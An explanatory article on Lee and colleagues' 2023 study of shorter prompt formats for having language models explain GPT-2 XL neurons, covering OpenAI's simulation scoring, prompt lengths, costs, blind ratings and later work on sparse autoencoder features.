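# Simpler prompts for automated neuron explanations: the findings of Lee et al. (2023)

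## How language models explain and score neurons

Automated neuron explanation uses one language model to study the neurons, or small units, of another. The explaining model receives examples of text that a neuron responded to and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) compared the standard layout of those examples with four simpler ones, which made the prompts 1.7 to 2.6 times shorter. The simpler layouts clearly improved the explanations written by GPT-3.5. With the stronger GPT-4, the layouts performed about equally, with no statistically significant difference overall.

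The layout Lee's team replaced came from OpenAI, which made both of those models. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Lee's team also took one of their main measures of a good explanation from that project.

### Tokens, neurons and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In the GPT family each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the part after it, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result. The neurons in OpenAI's study are the units of the MLP. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

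activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

That gives one number for every token, the activation, which is higher when the neuron responds more strongly. Since attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and almost none in the next. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples from OpenAI's study. One neuron responds to words for moving on foot (ran, danced, tiptoed). Another responds to "together", but only after "get", and a third responds to the point where a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5 breaks its pattern.

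Researchers want to explain individual neurons because, according to OpenAI, a model's outputs alone may not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. Traditionally, a person reads the texts that activate a neuron and guesses what they have in common. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400). At ten minutes per neuron, an assumed but plausible figure, one person would need 51,200 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counted 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also small for its time.

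### From excerpts to an explanation

The procedure of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives language models three jobs. The subject model is the one whose neurons need explaining, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes the explanations and the simulator tests them; GPT-4 did both. For each neuron it goes like this:

1. Run the subject model over many excerpts of 64 tokens, drawn at random from its training text, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
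2. Find the excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
3. Show five of them to the explainer, with each token's activation next to it, along with a few worked examples of the task. The explainer returns a phrase such as "days of the week".
4. Give the simulator that phrase and some other excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
5. Correlate the predictions with the true activations. The result is the explanation's score.

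Published accounts disagree about how many excerpts OpenAI used. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts (3.84 million tokens) and showed the explainer the top five. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. Most likely, 20 and five are both correct but refer to different steps. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who adapted the procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, kept the top 20 excerpts and passed five of those to GPT-4. They also happened to use 50,000 excerpts, from a different collection of web text. For OpenAI's own run, 60,000 seems more likely to be correct, since Lee's team worked with OpenAI's code and released explanations.

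A second, more important disagreement is about which excerpts the simulator is tested on. Pichat and colleagues describe it as predicting activations on the same excerpts the explainer had seen. Lee's team describes the test text as unseen, and Cunningham's version also tests on other excerpts. Testing on unseen text makes more sense, because otherwise an explanation that merely lists the words in five excerpts would do very well.

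According to Pichat's team, OpenAI found that showing the explainer more than five excerpts did not noticeably raise the scores, and that adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores.

In step 4, the simulator's prediction is an average. Choi and colleagues explain that the method weights each number from 0 to 10 by the probability the simulator assigns to it. If the simulator assigns a probability of one half to 8 and one half to 10, the prediction is 9. OpenAI wrote the prompt so that a single pass through the simulator yields these probabilities for all the tokens. The method requires access to the probabilities, which OpenAI's public service did not provide for GPT-4 in 2023, so both Cunningham's team and Lee's team used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

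### The simulation score

The score is the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i and pᵢ for the predicted one, with ā and p̄ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

A score of 1 means that the predictions follow the activations perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In an invented example, a neuron has two candidate explanations, "days of the week" and "words about the future", and each is scored on the same five-token excerpt.

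| | Call | me | Tuesday | or | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about the future" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The true activations and the predictions in the second row both average 2. Subtracting 2 from every value, multiplying the results for each token and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0 = 52. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the true activations and 62 for the predictions, so r = 52/√(48 × 62), or about 0.95. "Days of the week" gets a very good score despite missing the weak response to "tomorrow".

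The rival explanation scores exactly 0, even though the neuron responds a little to "tomorrow". The neuron's activation on that token is 2, which is its average, so predicting a high activation there doesn't raise the score. The penalty for missing "Tuesday" cancels the credit for correctly predicting zero for the other three tokens.

In this example, "Tuesday" alone contributes 42 of the 52, so a few strong activations can decide the score. The correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 would score a perfect 1 even though they are half the true values. This is useful because the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 has no fixed relation to any neuron's units. Scores can also fall below zero, as with "actions performed by a subject or object", an explanation that Cunningham's team lists at −0.11.

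### Top-and-random sets

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each of OpenAI's scores is based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Researchers call this mixture a top-and-random set. At 64 tokens per excerpt, it contains 640 tokens.

Scoring includes the top excerpts because most neurons respond rarely. If a neuron activates strongly in one excerpt out of a hundred, ten random excerpts would contain no strong activation about 90% of the time. In those cases, the score would mostly measure how well the simulator predicted small fluctuations, and if the true activations did not vary at all, the formula would divide by zero. The random excerpts help catch explanations that are too broad. If the explanation of the invented neuron above were "nouns", the simulator would predict high activations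 throughout the random text, where the true activations are near zero.

Cunningham and colleagues consider purely random text the better test if the sample is large enough, but they used the mixture because their sample was small. They found, as OpenAI had, that scores on random excerpts alone are markedly lower. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) call the mixture the standard in the literature and note that the extra top excerpts bias the result. A simulation score therefore mostly measures how well an explanation fits a neuron's strongest responses, and OpenAI worded its own claim in the same way.

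### What OpenAI found

OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The average score was 0.15, according to Pichat, and scores fell in the later layers. The number of neurons scoring at least 0.8 seems to be well over 1,000. Huang and colleagues put it at about 1,700, and the 1,000 best neurons in Lee's study score between 0.83 and 0.98, so several hundred more could score between 0.8 and 0.83. Even 1,700 is only about one neuron in 180, and OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

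The low scores could be due to the explainer or the neurons, and there is evidence for both. More capable explainers earned higher average scores, though the gains were slow, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 come up with possible counterexamples, then revise the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. So the explainer had room to improve, and a better prompt might help.

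But people's explanations scored low too. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and no short phrase will fit such a neuron well. OpenAI's researchers also tried explaining weighted combinations of neurons, which they called directions. They started from a random combination, had the explainer describe it, adjusted the weights to raise the score, and repeated these steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that in the layer OpenAI tested, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the search optimised for the score, but it still suggests that single neurons are often the wrong thing to explain. Scores also dropped sharply as the subject model grew, which was a problem because the researchers hoped eventually to apply the method to OpenAI's largest models.

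OpenAI did check that the correlation tracked something beyond itself. People shown competing explanations tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. The researchers also compared the correlation with a more demanding test, ablation scoring, in which they overwrote the neuron's activations while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how far its next-token predictions moved:

ablation score = 1 − (shift when simulated activations replace the true ones) / (shift when the neuron's average replaces them)

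Ablation scoring gives an explanation 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than a constant. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the correlation was a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute.

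### Features, detection and fuzzing

Since 2024, much of this work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to re-express a model's internal activity in a larger number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike a polysemantic neuron, will stand for one thing. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's score to compare SAE features with several other ways of splitting up the same activity. The features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers but had little advantage in the last one.

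An SAE can have millions of features, and running the simulator on all of them takes a lot of compute. Paulo's team proposed scores that need less compute, two of which have become popular. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and a set of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. If the explanation is "days of the week", the model should accept marks around "Tuesday" and reject marks around "or".

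Detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no judgements instead of predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little, because a feature's activation is zero on almost every token and the main difficulty is identifying the exceptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind these methods, found that scoring five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens by simulation and fewer than 800 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the measures are related, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

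Newer papers usually report accuracies. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) still uses detection. Accuracies and OpenAI's correlations are on different scales, so an accuracy of 0.75 is not five times as good as a simulation score of 0.15.

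## The four shorter prompts and what they save

OpenAI's prompt puts each token of an excerpt on its own line, followed by a tab and the token's activation. Lee and colleagues call this layout Original. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reuses OpenAI's prompt and shows the text around the excerpts. The prompt opens with instructions to summarise in a single sentence what the neuron responds to, without listing example words. A few worked examples follow, then the excerpts for the neuron in question and the start of a sentence for the explainer to finish.

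Bills and colleagues report that two members of the OpenAI team, Dan Mossing and Steven Bills, ran many experiments before settling on the prompts.

### One excerpt in five formats

Take an invented excerpt of ten tokens: "We get together on Fridays and we sing together." The neuron resembles the one OpenAI found that responds to "together" only after "get". It also responds weakly to "get" itself. In the Original format, the excerpt looks like this:

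```
We          0
get         3
together    10
on          0
Fridays     0
and         0
we          0
sing        0
together    0
.           0
```

The values are whole numbers because OpenAI's code scales a neuron's positive activations to integers from 0 to 10. If the neuron is active on only a small share of the tokens, the code adds a second list that repeats only the pairs with non-zero activations. Here that list would have two lines, "get 3" and "together 10".

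Lee's team had two complaints about Original. First, it takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text, since every line needs the token, a tab, a number and a line break. The ten tokens above become 40, and the second list adds another eight. Second, the numbers keep interrupting the text, which makes it unnatural and hard for a person to follow. A language model might not have the same difficulty, so the team had to compare the explanations to find out.

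The four replacements all keep the excerpt as running text. They differ in how they show which tokens activated the neuron strongly. With simplified labels, they look like this:

| Format | The same excerpt |
|---|---|
| Summary | We get together on Fridays and we sing together. Strongly activating: together |
| Highlight | We get [together] on Fridays and we sing together. |
| HS (Highlight Summary) | We get [together] on Fridays and we sing together. Strongly activating: together |
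| AVHS (Activation Value + Highlight Summary) | We get [together] on Fridays and we sing together. Strongly activating: together (10) |

Original already repeats the non-zero pairs for rarely active neurons, so the list in Summary is not entirely new. For those neurons, Summary differs mainly by replacing the long column of tokens and numbers with a readable sentence.

### The threshold

A token counts as strongly activating if its activation is at or above the 90% quantile, the value that separates the top tenth of activations from the rest. In the invented excerpt, the first "together" has an activation of 10, "get" has 3, and the other eight tokens have 0. Only the first "together" is in the top tenth, so "get" is not marked.

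The paper's text does not specify which activations the quantile covers, and this affects which tokens are marked. A separate threshold for each 64-token excerpt would mark six or seven tokens in every one. If a neuron responds to only one word per excerpt, most of the marked tokens would be ones it barely responded to, unless the code also removes near-zero values. A single threshold for all five excerpts would mark about 32 of their 320 tokens, and could mark ten in one excerpt and two in another. A threshold based on all the text OpenAI ran through GPT-2 XL would be much lower for most neurons and would mark many more tokens, because the five excerpts are the ones with the neuron's highest activations.

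Marking a fixed share of tokens also suits some neurons better than others. If a neuron is active on half of the tokens in its excerpts, marking only the top tenth leaves four fifths of its active tokens unmarked. The explainer might then describe only the strongest cases and miss the broader pattern.

### What each format leaves out

Summary leaves out position. The excerpt contains "together" twice, and the list doesn't show which one activated the neuron. With five excerpts, the explainer might detect that "get together" recurs, but the lists wouldn't show that the neuron didn't activate on "sing together", which is the best evidence that "get" matters. For a neuron that responds to days of the week wherever they occur, Summary would lose almost nothing.

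Highlight keeps each word's position, so the explainer can compare the marked "together" with the unmarked one. It leaves out the strength of the response, so activations of 10 and 6 get the same brackets. HS adds no information to Highlight, because its list only repeats the bracketed words. If HS works better, it must be because the repetition helps the explainer focus on the important words.

AVHS restores the numbers for the marked tokens. As Lee and colleagues describe the format, it gives values only for strongly activating tokens, so it omits weak activations as well as zeros. In the example, the explainer could not tell "get", which had an activation of 3, from "Fridays", which had an activation of 0. AVHS is therefore more concise than Original but provides somewhat less information. Lee and colleagues write that the amount is the same, because AVHS mainly omits zeros.

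How much this matters depends on the neuron. Here, the weak response to "get" is a clue to what the neuron does. For other neurons, weak activations may be close to noise, and leaving them out could help the explainer. Missing them also has little effect on the simulation score. The Original prompt also loses some detail because it rounds activations and shows every negative one as 0.

### Prompt lengths

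Lee's team measured the average length of the whole prompt over 50 neurons.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Times shorter than Original | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | – | – |
| Summary | 959 | 2.44 | 59% |
| Highlight | 886 | 2.64 | 62% |
| HS | 1,032 | 2.27 | 56% |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 1.72 | 42% |

None of these savings comes close to the factor of four in the complaint about Original. That factor applies only to the excerpts, while the token counts cover the entire prompt, including the instructions and the worked examples. The excerpts in the worked examples also shrank, because the team converted them to each new format. But the instructions and the sample explanations did not get four times shorter, and the brackets and lists add some tokens.

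If the instructions are about equally long in all the formats, the averages give a rough estimate of each part's length. HS is Highlight plus a list, so the list takes about 1,032 − 886 = 146 tokens. HS is also Summary plus brackets, so the brackets take about 1,032 − 959 = 73. Removing the list from Summary leaves about 813 tokens for the plain excerpts and the rest of the prompt, so even a prompt with neither the list nor the brackets would be only about 2.9 times shorter than Original.

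If Original adds three tokens for every token of plain text, the excerpts in the prompt contain about (2,338 − 813)/3, or 508, tokens of plain text, and somewhat fewer if many of the 50 prompts included the second list. The neuron's own five excerpts account for 320 of these tokens, and the rest belong to the worked examples. A tenth of 508 is about 51 marked tokens, for which 73 tokens of brackets and 146 tokens of lists are plausible. The lengths are therefore consistent with a threshold that marks about a tenth of the text in the prompt, but they don't show whether the code sets it for each excerpt or for all five together.

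The length of AVHS is harder to explain. It uses 328 more tokens than HS, which is more than six for each of the 51 marked tokens. Adding a number to each item in a list shouldn't take that many. Lee and colleagues say that AVHS combines the earlier prompts "with variations", but they don't describe the variations. Perhaps it gives each value twice, or lists weaker activations as well. If it lists every non-zero activation, the claim that it contains as much information as Original is correct after all, and the description of the format is too narrow. The notes to the team's public code don't settle this, because they list new explainers for Summary, Highlight and HS but none for AVHS.

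### Room in the context window

Prompt length mattered partly because of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Most of the models Lee's team used had a window of about 4,096 tokens. The team considered the Original prompt close to that limit, although it filled only 57% of the window on average. Its excerpts take 256 tokens each, so about six more would fit. The Summary prompt needs roughly 82 tokens per excerpt, including the excerpt's share of the list, so more than 35 extra excerpts would fit.

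It isn't clear that the space saved by shorter prompts would have helped. With its own format, OpenAI had gained little from using more than five excerpts. Lee and colleagues suggested using the space for worked examples or longer excerpts, but they gave every format the same worked examples, so they didn't test whether a fuller prompt would do better. This argument for shorter prompts is also weaker now than in 2023 because newer models have much larger context windows.

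It may also help explain why researchers kept using OpenAI's layout. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to models that process images as well as text. Its simulator receives a column of tokens, each marked "unknown", and fills in the values.

### What the shorter prompts save in money

OpenAI charges for its models by the token, so a shorter prompt lowers the cost of each explanation. Lee's team estimated that explaining 1,000 neurons cost $200 with GPT-4 and $2.50 with GPT-3.5, and that simulating and scoring cost another $80. These amounts are totals for all five prompt formats.

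It makes sense to divide the $200 explanation cost by prompt length, because the explainer's answer is only a short phrase and most of the tokens are in the prompt. The average prompts for the five formats total 6,575 tokens. Original accounts for 36% of that, or about $71, and Summary for 15%, or about $29. An equal split is more reasonable for the scoring cost, at $16 per format, because the simulator receives only the finished explanation.

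The table shows the resulting estimates for 1,000 neurons, at 2023 prices.

| Format | GPT-4, explaining only | GPT-4, with scoring | GPT-3.5, explaining only | GPT-3.5, with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $71 | $87 | $0.89 | $16.89 |
| Summary | $29 | $45 | $0.36 | $16.36 |
| Highlight | $27 | $43 | $0.34 | $16.34 |
| HS | $31 | $47 | $0.39 | $16.39 |
| AVHS | $41 | $57 | $0.52 | $16.52 |

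With GPT-4, switching from the Original prompt to Summary cuts the cost of explaining by 59% and the total cost by 48%. For all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the total would fall from about $26,800 to about $13,900.

Lee and colleagues describe their prompts as two to three times more efficient, which is true of the explaining step for every format except AVHS. But with GPT-3.5, explanations were so cheap that the choice of prompt hardly affected the total cost if every explanation was also scored. Summary saved about 53 cents per 1,000 neurons, or 3% of that total, which would come to about $160 for the whole of GPT-2 XL.

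This means that the two advantages of the shorter prompts mostly apply to different models: better explanations with GPT-3.5, and lower costs with GPT-4.

The percentage saving also depends on how researchers score the explanations. They would keep most of it, even with GPT-3.5, if they scored only a small sample or used a cheaper test. Lee's team also used OpenAI's Ada model to compare how similar the explanations were in meaning, which cost two cents per 1,000 neurons for all five formats.

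Detection and fuzzing fall in between. In EleutherAI's comparison, they needed about a thirtieth as many prompt tokens as simulation. If the cost of scoring fell by the same factor, from $16 to about 53 cents, the total with GPT-3.5 would be about $1.42 per 1,000 neurons for Original and $0.90 for Summary. The shorter prompt would then save 37% instead of 3%, though the difference would still be only about 50 cents.

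## Whether the explanations improved

Lee and colleagues tested the five formats in four ways. They scored explanations by simulation, compared them with explanations OpenAI had published, tried the formats on invented neurons whose correct explanations they knew, and rated explanations without seeing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the shorter formats did clearly better on three of the four tests. With GPT-4, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

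### Which neurons they explained

OpenAI had published its explanations and scores on a website called NeuronViewer, and Lee's team used those scores to choose neurons. They drew four samples:

- random neurons, 20 from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers;
- "random interpretable" neurons, also 20 per layer, drawn only from neurons with a published score above 0.35;
- the 20 neurons with the highest published scores in each layer;
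- the 1,000 neurons with the highest published scores in the whole model, most of them in the first few layers.

The samples total 3,880 neurons, but the last two overlap, so there were fewer distinct neurons. GPT-4 cost far more, so the team used it on only ten neurons per layer from each of the first two samples.

Most neurons in GPT-2 XL have no explanation that scores well under any prompt, so testing on them shows little about which prompt is better. It therefore makes sense to include neurons with high published scores, but doing so also biases the comparison towards the Original prompt.

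### Simulation

The simulator was GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. These are the average simulation scores, rounded to three decimals:

| Format | GPT-3.5, random | GPT-3.5, interpretable | GPT-3.5, combined | GPT-4, random | GPT-4, interpretable | GPT-4, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 0.172 | 0.121 | 0.228 | 0.175 |
| Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 0.212 | 0.124 | 0.225 | 0.174 |
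| Highlight | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.189 | 0.124 | 0.224 | 0.174 |
| HS | 0.124 | 0.283 | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.217 | 0.168 |
| AVHS | 0.109 | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.222 | 0.172 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Summary raised the combined average from 0.172 to 0.212, a gain of 24%. The standard error of each average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of neurons to another, was at most 0.0041. The standard error of a difference between two formats is therefore at most √(0.0041² + 0.0041²), or 0.0058. Summary's gain is about seven times that, and a difference of more than two standard errors is usually considered statistically significant. Highlight had the smallest gain, at about three standard errors.

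The scores were still low. On random neurons, Summary averaged 0.125, so most of its explanations predicted very little.

With GPT-4, Original averaged 0.1745 and Summary 0.1742. This sample was smaller, and the true difference could be up to about 0.016 in either direction. But if Summary had helped GPT-4 as much as it helped GPT-3.5, the test would almost certainly have detected the gain.

The main weakness of this test is that the simulator may not have been good enough to use anything GPT-4's explanations added. With the shorter formats, GPT-3.5's explanations had higher combined averages than GPT-4's, although the human raters preferred GPT-4's.

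### How the choice of neurons favours Original

With GPT-4, Original came first on the interpretable neurons but fourth on the random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute its first place to how they chose the interpretable neurons. They included a neuron only if GPT-4 had already explained it well using Original.

An invented example shows how this creates a bias. Suppose that Original and Summary get these scores on four neurons:

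| Neuron | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of all four | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average where Original scores above 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The formats are equally good overall. But the cut-off keeps neuron B, which suits Original, and drops neuron C, which suits Summary.

The real bias is probably much smaller, because Lee's team had GPT-4 write new explanations for Original instead of reusing the published ones. If a neuron passed the cut-off because of one lucky phrase, that luck wouldn't carry over to the new explanation. Some neurons probably did pass by luck. The selected neurons all had published scores above 0.35, but GPT-4's new explanations for them averaged 0.23 with the same format. On random neurons the drop was smaller, from about 0.15 in OpenAI's study to 0.12. The weaker simulator and the lack of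 OpenAI's revision step probably explain part of both drops.

Original's lead over Summary on the interpretable neurons was only 0.003, less than one standard error, so it may be due to chance. For GPT-3.5, the bias strengthens the team's main finding, since Summary scored higher even on neurons that OpenAI's format had already explained well.

### Similarity to the published explanations

Simulation was expensive, so Lee's team also developed a cheaper test, AdaCS. OpenAI's Ada model converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. AdaCS is the cosine similarity between the embedding u of the new explanation and the embedding v of the published one:

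cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The team ran this test on all four samples, using only GPT-3.5. Original averaged 0.847, Summary and HS 0.880, and Highlight and AVHS about 0.872. Summary's gain over Original ranged from 0.021 on the top 1,000 neurons to 0.042 on the random interpretable ones. The smallest gain was more than six standard errors.

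It is hard to tell how much better an explanation gets when AdaCS rises by 0.03. All the averages were between 0.82 and 0.90, even for random neurons, and the paper doesn't report the similarity between explanations of unrelated neurons, which would show the scale's effective minimum.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the published explanations. AdaCS therefore measures agreement with GPT-4, and an explanation that repeats one of GPT-4's mistakes gets a high score. This matters most for the random neurons, whose published explanations were mostly poor. Wording could also affect the score. For one neuron, Lee's team had both the explanation "words related to retail and stores" and a longer one that listed "retailers", "shops" and "store" as examples. The two mean nearly the same thing, but their embeddings would differ somewhat.

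GPT-4 wrote the published explanations using the Original format. If the format affected the wording, explanations generated with Original should have had an advantage in matching the published ones, but they were the least similar in every sample.

### The neuron puzzles

OpenAI's researchers had also created 19 neuron puzzles, which are activation patterns designed to match a particular explanation. These let Lee's team compare explanations with a correct answer instead of relying on GPT-4 to evaluate them. The team generated three explanations per puzzle with each format and measured their AdaCS similarity to the correct one.

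Summary scored slightly higher than Original on average, with 0.850 against 0.842 for GPT-3.5 and 0.866 against 0.856 for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues call the results "on the edge of statistical significance", which seems generous, since by their figures the gains are only about 1 to 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the prompts puzzle by puzzle might give a clearer result, though there are only 19 puzzles.

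The puzzles are also the only test in which all four shorter formats beat Original with GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the shorter formats helped GPT-4 a little too.

### Blind ratings

Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations. Each judged 48 random interpretable neurons, one from each layer, for each of the two explainers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 240 evaluations per explainer. For each neuron, they looked at its activations on NeuronViewer, rated five unlabelled explanations from 1 to 5, and picked the best. The team didn't use crowdworkers because it thought the task required too much expertise.

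| Format | GPT-3.5, average rating | GPT-3.5, picked as best | GPT-4, average rating | GPT-4, picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.49 | 14% | 4.37 | 20% |
| Summary | 4.31 | 33% | 4.40 | 20% |
| Highlight | 4.05 | 18% | 4.27 | 18% |
| HS | 4.20 | 20% | 4.35 | 22% |
| AVHS | 3.84 | 15% | 4.31 | 20% |

With GPT-3.5, Summary led Original by 0.82 points, or about nine standard errors. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the new formats produce explanations people find better. Summary also brought GPT-3.5 almost level with GPT-4, at about an eightieth of the cost of generating the explanations.

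With GPT-4, Summary led by 0.03 points, less than half a standard error. The raters picked each format as best about a fifth of the time, as expected if they had chosen at random. Original already averaged 4.37 out of 5, which left little room to improve.

The raters didn't know which format had produced each explanation, but they weren't neutral, because they had designed the new prompts and may have recognised the style of some explanations. NeuronViewer also shows GPT-4's published explanation beside the activations. Raters were instructed not to rely on it, but seeing it could have led them to prefer explanations that resembled it. If so, the ratings share some of AdaCS's bias.

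### The average ranks

Lee and colleagues rank the formats from 1 to 5 on seven results, four with GPT-3.5 and three with GPT-4, and average the ranks. Summary has the best average at 1.43, followed by HS at 2.43, AVHS at 3.43, and Highlight and Original, both at 3.86. They therefore recommend Summary.

The average ranks make Summary's advantage look larger and more consistent than it was, because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. In the GPT-4 ratings, for example, Summary ranks first and Original second, with a difference of 0.03 points. In the AdaCS test, HS ranks ahead of Summary by 0.0001.

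Only three of the seven results show a statistically clear advantage over Original: simulation, AdaCS and the ratings, all with GPT-3.5. If the other four count as five-way ties, every format gets the middle rank of 3 on each. Summary's average rank then worsens from 1.43 to 2.29, almost equal to HS, which stays at 2.43. Original stays at 3.86.

The GPT-3.5 results better show which part of the new formats helped. Adding a list of strongly activating tokens to Highlight, which turns it into HS, raised the simulation score from 0.189 to 0.207 and the rating from 4.05 to 4.20. Adding brackets to Summary, which also produces HS, didn't help. So the list seems to matter more than the brackets, even though it doesn't show where in the text each token occurred. Perhaps most of the neurons that GPT-3.5 could explain respond to certain words almost anywhere they appear.

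Adding activation values to HS, which gives AVHS, lowered the rating to 3.84. Lee's team concluded that explainers struggle with too much complexity. The ratings support this conclusion for activation values and GPT-3.5, but there is no good evidence that it holds for GPT-4.

### Later tests of the format

Choi and colleagues directly compared marked text with OpenAI's older layout, a list of tokens and activations. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to explain neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They suspected that activation values made the text hard for the explainer to follow, so they put strongly activating tokens in curly brackets instead, citing Lee's paper as a precedent. Across 2,000 random neurons, the marked text led to higher simulation scores than the list.

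That comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Choi's team had trained the simulator on explanations written from marked text. The team repeated the test on 100 neurons with a simulator that had no such training, and the old layout again did worse. This is the best evidence that the advantage of simpler prompts wasn't limited to GPT-2 XL and GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model too, so the test doesn't show that stronger explainers benefit.

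Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *FADE*, and wrote that their result contradicted Choi's. They compared bracketed tokens with what they call numerical input on neurons and SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 model, and numerical input did slightly better. One of their measures, purity, tests whether a unit responds strongly only to text that fits its explanation. With numerical input, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64 for neurons and from 0.69 to 0.72 for SAE features.

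The two results are compatible because Puri's numerical input, unlike OpenAI's layout, shows each sentence as ordinary text followed by a short list of the most relevant words and their activations, such as "harmonies" with 9 and "church" with 6. This is close to Summary with values added. Puri's result therefore fits Lee's finding that a list after the text works at least as well as brackets inside it.

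Later experiments also suggest that activation values don't hurt stronger explainers. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain SAE features, with and without the values:

| Prompt | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text with activation values | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Marked text without activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
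| Random explanation, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Chain of thought, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning before it answers, took much longer and didn't help. The effect of including values in the prompt was much smaller than the variation between features. With values included, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

Earlier experiments by EleutherAI led to a similar conclusion. The group tried adding chain of thought, activation values and the words that a feature makes the subject model more likely to produce next. None of these additions significantly raised the scores, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. But the extra information helped in some cases. One feature responded to a seemingly random mix of function words and punctuation, and the explainer identified what it did only when given the words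 the feature promoted, such as "she" and "her".

The choice of excerpts made more difference than these additions. Paulo's team got better scores on average by sampling from all the text that activated a feature instead of only the top examples. For a feature related to the word "buffer", the top examples led to an explanation about separation and protection, with a detection score of 0.74. A broader sample also included words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. But for a feature related to food, the broader sample hid the pattern, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

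Shorter prompts leave room for more excerpts, which helped slightly in both Paulo's and Puri's experiments. The evidence on worked examples is mixed. Puri and colleagues got better explanations with up to 20, while Choi and colleagues did best with one.

### Which formats researchers use now

Paulo's team adopted a format much like AVHS, with marked tokens and a list of their activations, and credited Lee's paper for it. Marked text is still common in 2026. *DLM-Scope* (2026) puts activating words between double angle brackets, *ADAG* (2026) uses double curly brackets, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses French quotation marks. These prompts most closely resemble Highlight, which did no better than Original in Lee's average ranks. None uses Summary, the format Lee's team recommended. With today's stronger explainers, the difference may be too small to matter, and marks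 have the advantage of showing where each token occurred.

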